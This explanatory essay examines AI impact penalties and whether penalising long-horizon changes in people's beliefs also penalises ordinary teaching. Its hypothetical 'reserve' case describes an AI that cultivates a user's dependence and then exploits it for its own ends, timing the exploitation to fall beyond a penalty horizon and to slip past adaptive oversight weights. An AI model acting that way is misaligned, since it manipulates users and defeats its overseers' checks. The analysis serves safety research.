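# Long-horizon penalties on changing people's beliefs, and their cost to teaching and advice

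## What is an impact penalty, and why would it count changes in people's beliefs?

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an artificial intelligence (AI) system's task reward, its score for doing its job, in proportion to how much the system changes the world. The task reward alone is not enough because a short job description leaves out nearly everything people care about. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the examples of AIs told to filter spam or cure one person's cancer. A weak system would do these jobs more or less as its makers intend, but a very powerful one could filter the spam by shutting down the internet, or remove the cancer by killing the patient. Designers could add safety clauses to the job, though they would need more of them as the system became more powerful. Armstrong and Levinstein propose keeping the job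 simple and making the system do it while changing little else.

Impact penalties are attractive because they might be simple to define. According to *Low impact*, an article from the AI-safety wiki Arbital, the hope is that "have fewer side effects" has a simple core, whereas a list of bad side effects would have to encode human values in all their complexity. But the penalty depends on how large a change is, not on whether the change is welcome. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner et al., 2021) discusses a plant where the penalty is based on the mass of waste released, which doesn't distinguish harmful waste from harmless waste. A measure of change in people's minds would similarly seem unable to distinguish learning from being fooled.

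### The formula and the baseline

Armstrong and Levinstein write the whole objective as

$$U = u - \mu R.$$

Here $u$ scores how well the system does its job, $R$ measures the impact, and $\mu$ is a positive number that sets how heavily impact counts (choosing it safely is a separate problem). They require $u$ to have a ceiling that the system can nearly reach without much difficulty, but they put no ceiling on $R$. To see why, suppose that doing nothing scores zero on both terms. An action then beats doing nothing only if $u$ is greater than $\mu R$. If every paperclip added another point without limit, enough paperclips could outweigh any impact. But if $u$ can never exceed 1, no action with $R$ above $1/\mu$ is worth taking. In an earlier post, *The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed*, Armstrong uses a paperclip maker whose score rises up to a thousand clips and then stays flat.

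An impact penalty also needs a baseline, the course of events with which it compares the actual one. *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) treats the baseline and the measure of deviation from it as separate design choices. *Low-Impact Agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) adds a third, the AI's model of the world, because the AI has to predict both courses of events before it can compare them.

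Armstrong and Levinstein take as their baseline the world in which nobody ever succeeds in switching the AI on. So that this world has a definite probability, they imagine the start signal running along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. The event $X$ is that the signal gets through, and $\neg X$ is that it does not. $R$ compares the AI's forecast of the world given $X$ with its forecast given $\neg X$. (Other designers use a null policy, the policy of doing nothing, for a system that is already running.)

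In the $\neg X$ world, people's beliefs still change as they read, argue, and ask their relatives for advice. A change in someone's beliefs is therefore measured against what they would have come to believe without the AI, which may be quite different from what they believed last week.

### Many variables, or one slice of the future

Comparing the two worlds atom by atom is hopeless, because every action rearranges atoms everywhere and the differences compound. Armstrong and Levinstein's first answer is coarse-graining. The designers choose millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and treat any two worlds that agree on all of them as the same. Nobody has to measure these quantities. The AI only has to estimate them, and the hope is that it cannot gain great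 power without disturbing some. If $V_w$ stands for the full list of values in world $w$, the penalty is

$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|.$$

In the smallest possible case, a single variable records whether a certain woman raises her pension contribution next year. If the AI forecasts a 60% chance that she will raise it with the AI on and a 40% chance with the AI off, the probability of each outcome differs by 0.2, and $R$ is 0.2.

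The formula has two oddities. A difference between probabilities cannot exceed 1, so $R$ has a ceiling, contrary to the general scheme. That is tolerable if $\mu$ is large enough, although impact beyond the ceiling would add nothing to the penalty. The second oddity is a bigger problem for measuring influence on people. The maximum picks out one combination of values, and with billions of variables each combination is very improbable. Suppose the AI's presence moves the world from one set of a million equally likely combinations to an entirely different million. $R$ is then only one in a million. Armstrong's post instead adds up the differences over all the combinations, which gives 2 in the same example, the largest value possible. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of their maximum, and a penalty meant to register many slight shifts in many people seems to need one.

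Armstrong and Levinstein sketch several other measures, and one of them, undetectability, does without a list of variables. If someone lived in London in the nineteenth century and no trace of them remains, so that nobody today could tell whether they existed, their impact was presumably very low. They apply the same test to the AI. They take a slice of the future, for instance everything that is the case 50 years after the moment of switching on, and ask whether an ideal reasoner could tell from it that the AI had run:

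$$R = \mathbb{E}'\left( \left| P(g \mid X, b) - P(g \mid \neg X, b) \right| \right),$$

where $g$ is an event in the slice, $b$ is background knowledge from before the switch, and $\mathbb{E}'$ is the AI's own expectation of what the ideal reasoner would conclude. The 50 years are this measure's penalty horizon, meaning how far into the future the penalty counts changes.

An ideal reasoner with the entire slice might always find some trace of the AI, however discreet it had been. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest giving the reasoner a growing random sample and noting the fraction of the data at which the evidence favours one hypothesis over the other by ten to one. As printed, their formula uses that fraction as the penalty, so larger impacts get smaller penalties. An AI that had rebuilt the planet would be detectable from a tiny sample and would receive almost no penalty. Using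 one minus the fraction would give the penalty they describe.

Coarse-graining and the slice of the future both use probabilities, so they leave out effects that the AI cannot foresee. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that changes the result of a very close election by serving a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits on election day. They do not want to count this as high impact, since many other small things could have changed the result. But $R$ does count deliberate persuasion, because it measures predictable change, and a system can deliberately change someone's mind only as far as it can predict how they will respond.

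### How beliefs get into the measure

The simplest way to make a penalty count changes in belief is for designers to include beliefs among the variables it measures, such as the share of a country's adults who trust their bank. They may have good reason to do so. Naiff and Goel point out that some penalties restrict only the AI's own power, and that an AI could get around these by convincing a human to act for it. A measure defined on the state of the world would count what that person did and, with the right variables, could count the persuasion too.

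But an impact penalty would count changes in beliefs even if nobody listed beliefs among its variables, because other variables depend on them. The variables in Armstrong's post include the ticket prices of travelling circuses and the number of funny cat pictures that people view each minute, which depend on what people like and think. Song (2020), in *Financial Illiteracy and Pension Contributions*, measured an effect of this kind on pension payments. The study randomly assigned more than 1,000 households in rural China to three groups. The control group heard only an explanation of a new pension scheme, a second group also saw calculations of the pension they could expect, and a third saw the calculations and had a lesson on compound interest. County records show that the households that had the lesson paid in 49 to 53 yuan more that year than the control group, whose average was 133 yuan.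 The calculations alone added 20 to 25 yuan. A later survey found that the lesson had improved people's understanding, so it is reasonable to credit much of the difference to what they had learned. The contribution figures cover only one year, but a farmer who joins at 30 draws the pension from 60, so if the higher payments continued, the lesson would affect the household's income three decades later.

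An impact penalty is even more likely to count changes in people's beliefs if it compares states of the world at a future time, because those states include bank records, letters, and brains.

People's beliefs about the AI count as well. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sealing the AI in a box, partly so that nobody outside can see that it is running, because otherwise its mere existence would make the two worlds differ. They concede that this may not be enough, since news that the AI had done anything at all could spread and affect economic policy or philosophy. Armstrong's post sets aside the long-term social effect of a successful low-impact AI as "somewhat tricky". *Low impact* gives a simpler example, in which an AI paints every car pink and the owners notice. Nobody wants the AI to prevent this, but a crude penalty would give it a reason to obscure the owners' vision, because their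 noticing is a consequence of what it did. So unless designers exempt the AI's messages and their consequences, what people learn from the system is part of its impact.

### Beliefs, values and behaviour

A belief change is a difference, relative to the baseline, in what a person takes to be true. A value change is a difference in what they want or care about, and a behaviour change is a difference in what they do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with the AI assistant Claude, gives an example that separates the three. Someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. After talking to an AI assistant, they might think the land is degraded scrubland, which is a belief change. They might know it is a forest but come to rank economic needs above protecting it, which is a value change. Or they might keep their beliefs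 and values but, being short of time, submit an AI-drafted public comment that misstates their position, which is only a behaviour change.

Sharma and colleagues ask whether a person's beliefs are accurate and whether the person's judgements and actions fit their own values. They say explicitly that a change in behaviour need not disempower anyone. An impact penalty contains no such test, so it would also count the change in belief if the AI corrected someone who had wrongly taken the forest for scrubland.

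The three can change separately, so it is risky to measure one and assume the rest. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found in an experiment that an AI's answer could strengthen or weaken a person's belief while their final decision stayed the same. A variable that recorded only decisions would miss this change, at least until the person gave up the weakened belief. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), personalised AI advice changed what participants did without detectably changing how they rated the AI, although those whose advice drew on their personal context reported feeling more influenced.

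The evidence on values is thinner. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate the immorality of short scenarios from 1 to 9 and then discuss some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their ratings. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and it was 6.81 two weeks later among the 47 who came back. Where it argued for strictness, which it did with only 26 people, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67. Ratings of scenarios discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed. However, the chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ones up, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people are asked again, which could explain some of the change. The neutral scenarios started near the middle, so they would show little of this drift.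 Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. Even so, a more lenient rating of a manager who promotes his relative falls short of a change in what a person cares about.

### The lesson and the reserve

Two cases illustrate the difficulty. In the first, "the lesson", a person asks an AI system to teach them how compound interest works. The system explains that interest itself earns interest, so 100 yuan at 5% a year grows to about 265 in twenty years, compared with 200 under simple interest. The person asked for this change in their beliefs, and the new belief is true. It may lead them to save more for the rest of their life.

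In "the reserve", the same system fosters the person's reliance on its judgement. It might answer each question about money in a way that leaves them slightly less inclined to work out the next one alone. Hardly anything else needs to change for years. Meanwhile, the system builds up an influence reserve, meaning loyalty, conviction or dependence that it could draw on later, when it recommends something that serves its own ends and the person goes along without checking.

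Sharma and colleagues found this sort of reliance in some of the 1.5 million conversations they analysed, where users asked the assistant's permission for basic decisions and told it "you know better than me". Severe cases were rare. Even the most common kind of severe risk they looked for appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and they do not regard deference as harmful in itself. Their data do not test the supposition that a system would cultivate such reliance in order to exploit it. The two cases can also start from the same request. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes one path in which a learner feels they have understood something, comes to rely on the AI's explanations, and ends up reasoning less independently.

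Must a penalty with a long enough horizon to cover the reserve also apply to the lesson? If so, can designers exempt the lesson, or separate the two kinds of influence, without also exempting the reserve?

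## Why would the penalty have to look far ahead?

Suppose a penalty counts only what people do, and its penalty horizon is twelve months. During the first year, the system from the reserve case builds up a person's reliance on its advice about money, while they save and spend as they would have without it. In month 18 the system recommends an investment that serves its own ends, and the person puts their savings into it without reading the terms. This is the activation of the influence reserve, the moment it first changes what someone does. The penalty doesn't count this investment, because it happens six months after the horizon ends. The penalty doesn't count the year of preparation either, because nobody behaved differently in that year.

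A cut-off also gives the system an incentive to delay. If a recommendation would earn the same reward in month 11 as in month 13, but would be penalized only in month 11, the system scores higher by waiting until month 13.

Designers could drop the cut-off and discount instead, so that the penalty counts every future step but gives each one less weight than the step before. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a change $k$ steps away gets the weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$, and all the weights together add up to 1. A change that starts after $n$ steps and then lasts for good therefore gets

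$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=n}^{\infty}\gamma^k = \gamma^n.$$

If the system takes one step per day and has a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 18 months (about 548 days) away is multiplied by $0.99^{548}$, or about 0.004. The penalty for a permanent change in behaviour that starts then would be about 0.4% of the penalty for the same change starting today. To raise that to about half, designers would need a discount factor of roughly 0.9987.

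A steeply discounted penalty gives the system no reason to delay if the system discounts its own rewards just as steeply, because a gain in month 18 is then also worth only 0.4% of a gain today. The system gains a reason to delay when it plans further ahead than the penalty looks. How far the penalty has to look therefore depends on how far ahead the system plans. A system that would cultivate someone for years in order to use them later must plan over years, so its penalty has to look years ahead too.

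### Measuring minds or forecasting behaviour

Designers might hope to catch the reserve in the first year, before it is activated. They could measure the belief itself, here how far the person thinks the system's advice needs checking. That belief changes early, so a short horizon would be enough, but the penalty would then depend on a model of the person's mind. Alternatively, they could forecast what the person will do in month 18 and penalize the system for it now. Behaviour is easier to observe than belief, but the forecast has to be accurate over a year and a half.

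Current models of minds leave a lot unexplained. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italians talk to a chatbot once a week for four weeks about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. The researchers knew each person's age, education, personality scores and trust in AI, and they analysed the emotional tone of the conversations. Their models still accounted for only 34% of the variation in how much people said their opinion had changed, and 26% of the variation in how strongly they held to their original arguments. A penalty has to measure belief against the baseline, which is harder than collecting these self-reports.

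Even a direct question about belief can be ambiguous. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbot conversations with 1,035 people, gives the example of the statement "AI can provide emotional support", which participants may interpret differently. The study suggests adding measures of behaviour, such as willingness to pay. However, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with its effects on behaviour. Even a penalty based on a perfect measure of beliefs could target the wrong ones if it didn't identify which will matter in month 18.

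A long forecast tends to make the penalty too small, because the less the AI can foresee, the more alike its two predictions become. Suppose that a year of encouraging reliance raises the chance that the person would follow a bad recommendation from 30% to 80%. If the recommendation is certain to come, the two predicted chances of the person following it differ by 0.5. If the forecast gives only a one-in-ten chance that it will come by month 18, they differ by 0.05. The person is just as reliant in both cases, but the penalty is ten times smaller in the second. Unlike uncertainty about the future, a faulty model of minds could make the penalty too large as easily as too small.

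### Inaction rollouts

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* describes how to make such a forecast and penalize the action responsible. Krakovna and her co-authors first show that if the baseline is a null policy of doing nothing from the start, an agent can have a reason to undo its own work, which they call offsetting. In their example, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an agent that has saved it keeps being penalized for the difference, and does better to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

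The stepwise baseline removes the incentive. At each step, it compares the actual state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its last action. The agent is penalized once for moving the vase, at the same time as it receives the reward, and putting the vase back would not cancel the penalty.

By itself, this baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent sets an intact vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, so there is hardly anything to penalize. By the time the vase breaks, both branches already include the agent putting it on the belt, so it breaks in the baseline too. An inaction rollout fixes this by simulating what happens if the agent does nothing from some point onwards.

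1. Start from the state just after the action, and simulate the agent doing nothing from then on.
2. Go back to the state just before the action, put inaction in its place, and again simulate the agent doing nothing from then on.
3. Compare the two simulated futures and charge the action for the difference now.

For the vase on the belt, the first simulation contains a breakage two steps later and the second does not. Designers could compare the futures at one chosen later step, which is simple to compute but ignores anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare discounted sums over the whole of each future:

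$$RV(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k V(s_k).$$

Here $s_k$ is the state after $k$ steps of inaction from state $s$, and $V$ is whatever quantity the designers want to protect. Let $V$ be 1 while the vase is whole and 0 after it breaks, and let $\gamma$ be 0.9. If the agent leaves the vase alone, the sum is 1. If it puts the vase on the belt, the sum is $0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19$. The difference is 0.81, or $0.9^2$, the weight the earlier formula gives to a permanent change two steps away.

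(The paper also prints a shortcut for computing the sum one step at a time, but the shortcut multiplies by $1-\gamma$ once too often at every step, so delayed effects would fade much faster than they should. The form that agrees with the sum is $RV(s) = (1-\gamma)V(s) + \gamma RV(s_1)$.)

Krakovna and colleagues tested the stepwise baseline on gridworlds, toy environments made of a few squares. In the vase environment, where an episode lasted 20 steps, no penalty with this baseline led to offsetting, but most penalties with the baseline of inaction since the start did. The agents had a perfect model of what would follow if they did nothing. Nobody has such a model of a person's next eighteen months, so the results provide little evidence about how well rollouts would work on people.

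The reserve poses a more basic difficulty, because a longer horizon would not help if the penalty measures what people do. After each answer about money, the rollout simulates a future in which the system says nothing more. This would expose some kinds of dependence, for instance if the person could no longer manage a budget alone and ran into debt. But the system never makes its month 18 recommendation in either simulated future, so the person's savings stay where they are and there is no difference to penalize.

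The stepwise penalty does apply when the system makes its recommendation, because the person's savings move and would not have moved if the system had stayed silent. But both sides of that comparison start with the person as they are in month 18, already disposed to agree, so the system is never penalized for creating that disposition. If the system gains more from the recommendation than it loses to that one penalty, the penalty has not discouraged any part of the plan.

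The penalty for a harmful action can also disappear if doing nothing at that moment would cause the harm anyway. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at almost any moment would cause a crash, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if someone has handed all their bills to an AI system and its silence would ruin their finances, the system would receive little penalty for damaging those finances by acting.

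Designers could include the system's later acts in the simulation, for example by adding the same recommendation to both futures and checking whether the person is readier to follow it after a year of the system's answers. That would reveal the reserve long before activation, if the designers thought to test the right recommendation. The measures that Krakovna and colleagues use avoid part of the problem in another way. Their $V$ represents what the agent could still reach, or how well it could achieve a given goal (its attainable utility), so it depends on what the agent could do later even though the agent does nothing in the rollout.

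### How long do the changes last?

If people soon reverted to their old beliefs, a reserve of changed beliefs would be gone before month 18, and the penalty could have a short horizon. Most experiments on AI persuasion stop when the conversation ends, but a few teams have followed up with participants later.

Hackenburg and colleagues waited longest before measuring people's views again. They randomly assigned people to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a chatbot that kept to a neutral subject. The persuaders argued for one of ten positions on British policy, typically for about 14 minutes. In September 2026, after a median of ten months, 2,782 of the 4,055 participants rated the same positions again. Among these people, the AI's effect relative to the neutral chat had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The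 human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment, an AI had raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus. When the participants received another pound about four and a half months later, the AI's effect on their donations was no longer detectable. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, meaning that they had not committed to its analysis in advance.

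In *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, Sheen (2025) had a chatbot running GPT-3.5 argue for legal kidney markets in one of four styles, while a control group wrote a paragraph about their own view. The study began with 632 Americans, of whom 350 remained after eighteen weeks. Sheen concludes that the change persisted, because those who had talked to the chatbot went from 3.95 to 4.27 on a nine-point scale. The control group went from 3.61 to 3.57. But when Sheen compared the changes in the two groups directly, the difference was significant only immediately afterwards and at one week, not at seven or eighteen weeks. This comparison is the relevant one for an impact penalty, because the control group stands in for the baseline. The gap of 0.36 points may be a real remnant of the original effect, but with so few people left, it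 could also be due to chance.

Some changes in belief last much longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group discussed something unrelated. In the first of two experiments, belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, on a 0–100 scale, and had not changed significantly after ten days or two months. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, but the effect was still 12.7 points assuming they had all returned to their original belief. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 748 people in that experiment, and still report that the effect remained after two months.

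Changes in people's opinions on policy seem to fade sooner than changes in their belief in conspiracy theories. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recontacted British adults one month after a conversation with GPT-4o, as part of an experiment with 29,560 people. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. One possible reason for the contrast is that a conversation can discredit the specific evidence for a conspiracy theory, while people go on hearing arguments on both sides of a policy. The method used to change a belief may matter less than the first results suggest. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), an AI tutor at first corrected misconceptions better than a textbook, but most of its lead had gone after two months, with both groups still ahead of a control group.

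In two studies, the effects of talking to an AI lasted at least two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that, in a study of 400 people, a conversation with an AI made participants readier to admit the limits of their knowledge, and that the gain was the same size 14 days later. The shifts in moral ratings that Teng and colleagues found also remained after two weeks, though the difference from the neutral chatbot was only just significant by then (p = 0.043, after removing two outliers).

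These results make the long forecast look difficult. Someone who knew only how far a conversation had moved a person would have to guess how much of the change would last. Nearly all of it remained after two months for conspiracy theories, but only about a seventh remained after ten months for British policy. The results also weaken the case for a very long horizon when the influence comes from a single conversation, since most of its effect on a policy opinion may be gone within a year.

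However, a reserve builds up over many conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues call the effect of repeated conversations an open question. In the four-week study by Carrillo and colleagues, people's convictions stayed mostly stable. But the chat window offered them ready-made replies for challenging the chatbot, such as asking whether it was sure, so the study is a weak test of what a system could do with someone who has stopped checking.

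None of these follow-ups measured loyalty to an AI system. They measured whether people still held an attitude, such as one about immigration or kidney sales, and an attitude can last without making people more willing to take the same system's advice again. The participants in the ten-month study were never told whether they had been talking to an AI. There is some evidence that building up trust would increase a system's influence, since both Costello and colleagues and Carrillo and colleagues found larger effects among people who trusted AI more. But those participants already had that trust when they arrived, so the finding does not show whether a system can build trust or how long it would last.

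*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) comes closest to measuring dependence. Over four weeks, a chatbot helped people judge what was true, but their accuracy on new items without its help declined. The paper attributes this at least partly to short-term dependence or tiredness, and it did not test whether people would have followed the chatbot into a mistake. To measure directly whether past advice makes people more likely to follow a bad recommendation, researchers would have to let an AI system advise people for months, withdraw it, and then have it return with a bad recommendation. They could then compare how often these people followed it with how often people who had never had the adviser did.

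## Does a penalty that reaches far enough also charge for ordinary teaching?

Suppose designers had solved the forecasting problems and could penalize an AI system today for everything its words will lead a person to do over the next two years. The penalty would apply both to the reserve that the system activates in month 18 and to the lesson on compound interest.

### A 24-month example

The numbers in this example are invented and serve only as an illustration. The lesson changes the person's behaviour by 0.1 units in the first month, and the effect fades by 10% a month as they forget or slip back into old habits. Over a penalty horizon of $H$ months, the changes add up to

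$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} 0.1 \times 0.9^k = 1 - 0.9^H,$$

which is 0.72 units at 12 months and 0.92 at 24. The reserve changes nothing until month 18, when it changes behaviour by 0.5 units at once.

With a 12-month horizon, the penalty for the reserve is zero for every value of $\mu$, while the penalty for the lesson is $0.72\mu$. Raising $\mu$ would therefore discourage teaching without deterring the reserve.

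With a 24-month horizon, the penalty on the reserve is $0.5\mu$. Let $g$ be the reserve's value to the system, on the same scale as its task reward. The penalty deters the reserve only if $0.5\mu > g$, so $\mu$ has to be above $2g$. The penalty on the lesson is then at least $0.92 \times 2g$, so the system will teach only if the task reward for the lesson exceeds about $1.84g$. If the lesson earns 3 points and the reserve is worth 1, any $\mu$ between 2 and about 3.26 deters the reserve and still allows the lesson. If each is worth 1 point, no value of $\mu$ does both.

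Doubling the horizon adds only 0.2 units to the lesson's total. The larger effect on the lesson comes from $\mu$. Once the penalty reaches the reserve, designers have a reason to set $\mu$ high enough to deter it, and the same $\mu$ applies to the lesson.

The cost also depends on how well the person remembers what they learned:

| How the lesson's effect fades | Total over 12 months | Total over 24 months | Task reward needed when the penalty deters the reserve |
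|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a month | 0.33 | 0.33 | more than 0.67g |
| 10% a month | 0.72 | 0.92 | more than 1.84g |
| Not at all | 1.20 | 2.40 | more than 4.8g |

To offset the penalty, a lesson that lasts needs about seven times the reward of one that people soon forget. If both earn the same reward, the system does better by teaching so that people soon forget the lesson.

The ceiling that Armstrong and Levinstein put on the task score does not remove the problem. If the score can never exceed 1, a single lesson can add at most 1 point, so the penalty rules out every lesson once the reserve is worth more than about 0.54. If the system has to teach a million people to reach the ceiling, each lesson adds about a millionth of a point, and the penalty allows it only if the reserve in that pupil is worth less than about half of that. This condition is hard to meet, because the system can benefit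 from a person's trust many times.

### The equal-charge argument

In the example, the lesson's effect is larger than the reserve's, and other numbers would reverse this. A more general argument, which is not taken from the literature, does not depend on the numbers. Let $D$ stand for the full list of measured differences from the baseline, including when each one occurs, and let $f$ be the formula that turns the list into a penalty. If a lesson and a reserve produce the same measured changes, then

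$$D_{\text{lesson}} = D_{\text{reserve}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(D_{\text{lesson}}) = f(D_{\text{reserve}}).$$

The formula may add up the changes, discount them or take the largest. If it uses only the list, it penalizes the lesson and the reserve equally.

Song's pension study suggests how this could happen. Households paid more after the lesson, but the county records would have looked the same if they had done so because an adviser they no longer questioned told them to.

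Designers would need to measure more to separate a real lesson from a real reserve, but more measurement wouldn't be enough. The two would differ somewhere, and designers could look for the difference by asking people to explain compound interest, or by seeing whether they check the adviser's next recommendation. The measurements for the two cases would then differ, and so could the penalties. But a formula that counts every difference as impact would add the gain in understanding to the penalty for the lesson, just as it would add the loss of independence to the penalty for the reserve. The larger change would get the larger penalty. To make the formula penalize understanding less than dependence, designers would have to build in the judgment that understanding is better.

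Five premises together produce the cost to teaching:

1. **Good and bad changes count alike.** *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* imagines a system that discovers a free way to capture carbon dioxide while doing its job. An impact penalty would discourage it from doing so. Designers could weaken this premise by treating influence differently according to its content or the means used. (Some designs do the opposite and restrict every change in people's values.)
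2. **The penalty measures beliefs or their effects.** Designers could exempt the system's answers, or measure what the system gains instead of how the person changes.
3. **The penalty horizon reaches activation.** A shorter horizon makes the lesson cheaper, but the reserve then costs nothing.
4. **The baseline lacks the AI's act.** Baselines of this kind are common in work on side effects, according to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). If the baseline already contained a similar lesson from a human teacher, the AI's lesson would add little.
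5. **The penalty applies to effects and ignores motives.** A person may learn the same thing from a system that is only answering the question as from one that is also trying to win their trust for later use. Designers could try to remove the second motive in training.

Each proposed way to avoid the conclusion drops or weakens at least one of these premises. The simplest reply is to keep all five and look for a better value of $\mu$.

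### Can designers find a safe value of μ?

Armstrong and Levinstein call the obvious way to set $\mu$ "tuning the dial". Designers start with $\mu$ so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it gradually until the AI takes an action that improves its task score. They warn that this does not seem especially safe, because nobody knows the right value of $\mu$ or how fast to approach it. Designers might lower it a million times with no effect, then skip past the safe values into dangerous ones on the next step.

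In the 24-month example, lowering $\mu$ makes the reserve, which is the dangerous plan, worthwhile before the lesson. Each plan becomes worthwhile when $\mu$ falls below its reward divided by its impact. If the lesson and the reserve are each worth 1 point, the reserve becomes worthwhile below 2 and the lesson only below about 1.09. Between these values, the system would cultivate dependence but refuse to teach. The designers would see no change in anyone's behaviour for the first 17 months. If they took this to mean that $\mu$ was still too high, they would lower it further.

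Replacing the penalty with a hard limit on the impact of each act would not help, because a limit that allowed the lesson (0.92 units) would also allow the reserve (0.5 units).

Smaller steps solve only part of the problem. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* points out that lowering $\mu$ in steps of a fixed size might always jump from inaction to unsafe behaviour. Designers could avoid this by lowering $\mu$ by a constant proportion each time, if they knew that harmful plans had far more impact than useful ones. Suppose that a useful plan scores 0.5 and has an impact of 1, while a harmful plan scores 1 and has an impact of 10. The useful plan beats doing nothing once $\mu$ is below 0.5, and the harmful plan beats the useful one only when $\mu$ is below about 0.056. Designers who started high and halved $\mu$ each time would be certain to land between those values. This works because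 the harmful plan has the greater measured impact, whereas the lesson has a greater measured impact than the reserve.

Armstrong and Levinstein have a deeper worry, that there may be no safe range of $\mu$. News of anything the AI does could spread, so any noticeable action might have a large impact. The AI would then either do nothing or have a large impact, whatever the value of $\mu$. The same problem arises in chaotic environments, where small actions make large differences. According to *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers*, this problem gets worse as systems become better at predicting the detailed consequences of their actions. A value of $\mu$ that suited one teaching system might therefore be too high for a successor that could foresee more of what its pupils would do with a lesson.

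Even if a safe range exists for some tasks, tuning cannot add information that the measure leaves out. In the same paper's chemical plant example, the penalty depends on the mass of waste. A high weight shuts the plant down, while a lower one lets it run but may favour a process that produces a small amount of mostly toxic waste. No weight makes the system prefer harmless waste. Similarly, no value of $\mu$ makes a system prefer a lesson to a reserve on the grounds that the lesson is better for the person.

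Experiments on other kinds of penalty have found that some settings make a system useless, while intermediate ones can work. *RLVP* (2026) penalizes a system for breaking rules on the way to its goal. Training with the penalty alone, and no reward for the outcome, reduced task success to zero in every run. *BSO* (2026) varied the strength of a safety penalty from 5 to 50 while training a small language model. Weak penalties left the model helpful but made its answers only slightly safer, and performance dropped from 40 upwards. The best balance was around 30. This is some evidence that a penalty can have a usable setting between too weak and too strong. However, the training in *BSO* distinguished safe responses from unsafe ones, which is the kind of information an impact penalty lacks.

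Designers might also let the weight adjust itself. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use a group of overseers, such as smaller AI models, to score each action that a system proposes. The overseers also score a cautious default, such as doing nothing, and the penalty is the total difference between the two sets of scores. Its weight, here written $\lambda$, changes after every action:

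$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

The loss $\ell_t$ measures how badly the last action turned out on a scale from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is the average loss the designers will tolerate, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. A bad outcome raises the weight and a harmless one lowers it. The method guarantees that the average observed loss will not stay above the target in the long run, even when an adversary chooses the situations, because a high enough weight makes the system fall back on the default. In tests on programming tasks and games, violation rates came close to the targets. On the programming tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that the researchers had deliberately misaligned.

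This approach doesn't require the designers to know the right weight, but it does rely on seeing the loss after each action. The reserve produces no visible loss for about 18 months. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the weight changes once a day, with $\eta$ at 0.1 and $\alpha$ at 0.05. Every day without a loss lowers the weight by 0.005, so over 548 days it falls by about 2.7. When the person finally loses their savings, the largest possible loss raises the weight by only 0.095. One such loss in 548 days is an average of about 0.2%, well within the 5% target, so the guarantee would hold even though the system's plan had succeeded. To prevent this, the overseers would have to count the growing dependence as a loss while it was happening, which requires them to tell it apart from learning.

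### Can an impact measure be neutral, safe and useful?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has made a broader argument about why impact penalties run into this kind of trouble. He thinks a value-agnostic impact measure, one that uses no information about what people care about, cannot both prevent every catastrophe and let the system do the work people want from it.

Two of the three properties are easy to combine. If the task score cannot exceed 1, a penalty of 2 for anything except inaction is value-agnostic and safe, but the system never does anything. Having no penalty is value-agnostic and useful, but unsafe. A measure that contained a full and correct account of human values could be safe and useful, but it would not be value-agnostic.

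Shah uses AlphaGo, a program that beat leading human players at the board game Go, to argue that the three conflict. If people had cared about human superiority at games above almost everything else, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe, though its physical effects could have been much the same. A measure with no information about values would therefore have to treat the two cases alike. It would either forbid a harmless program in the real world or permit a catastrophe in the imagined one.

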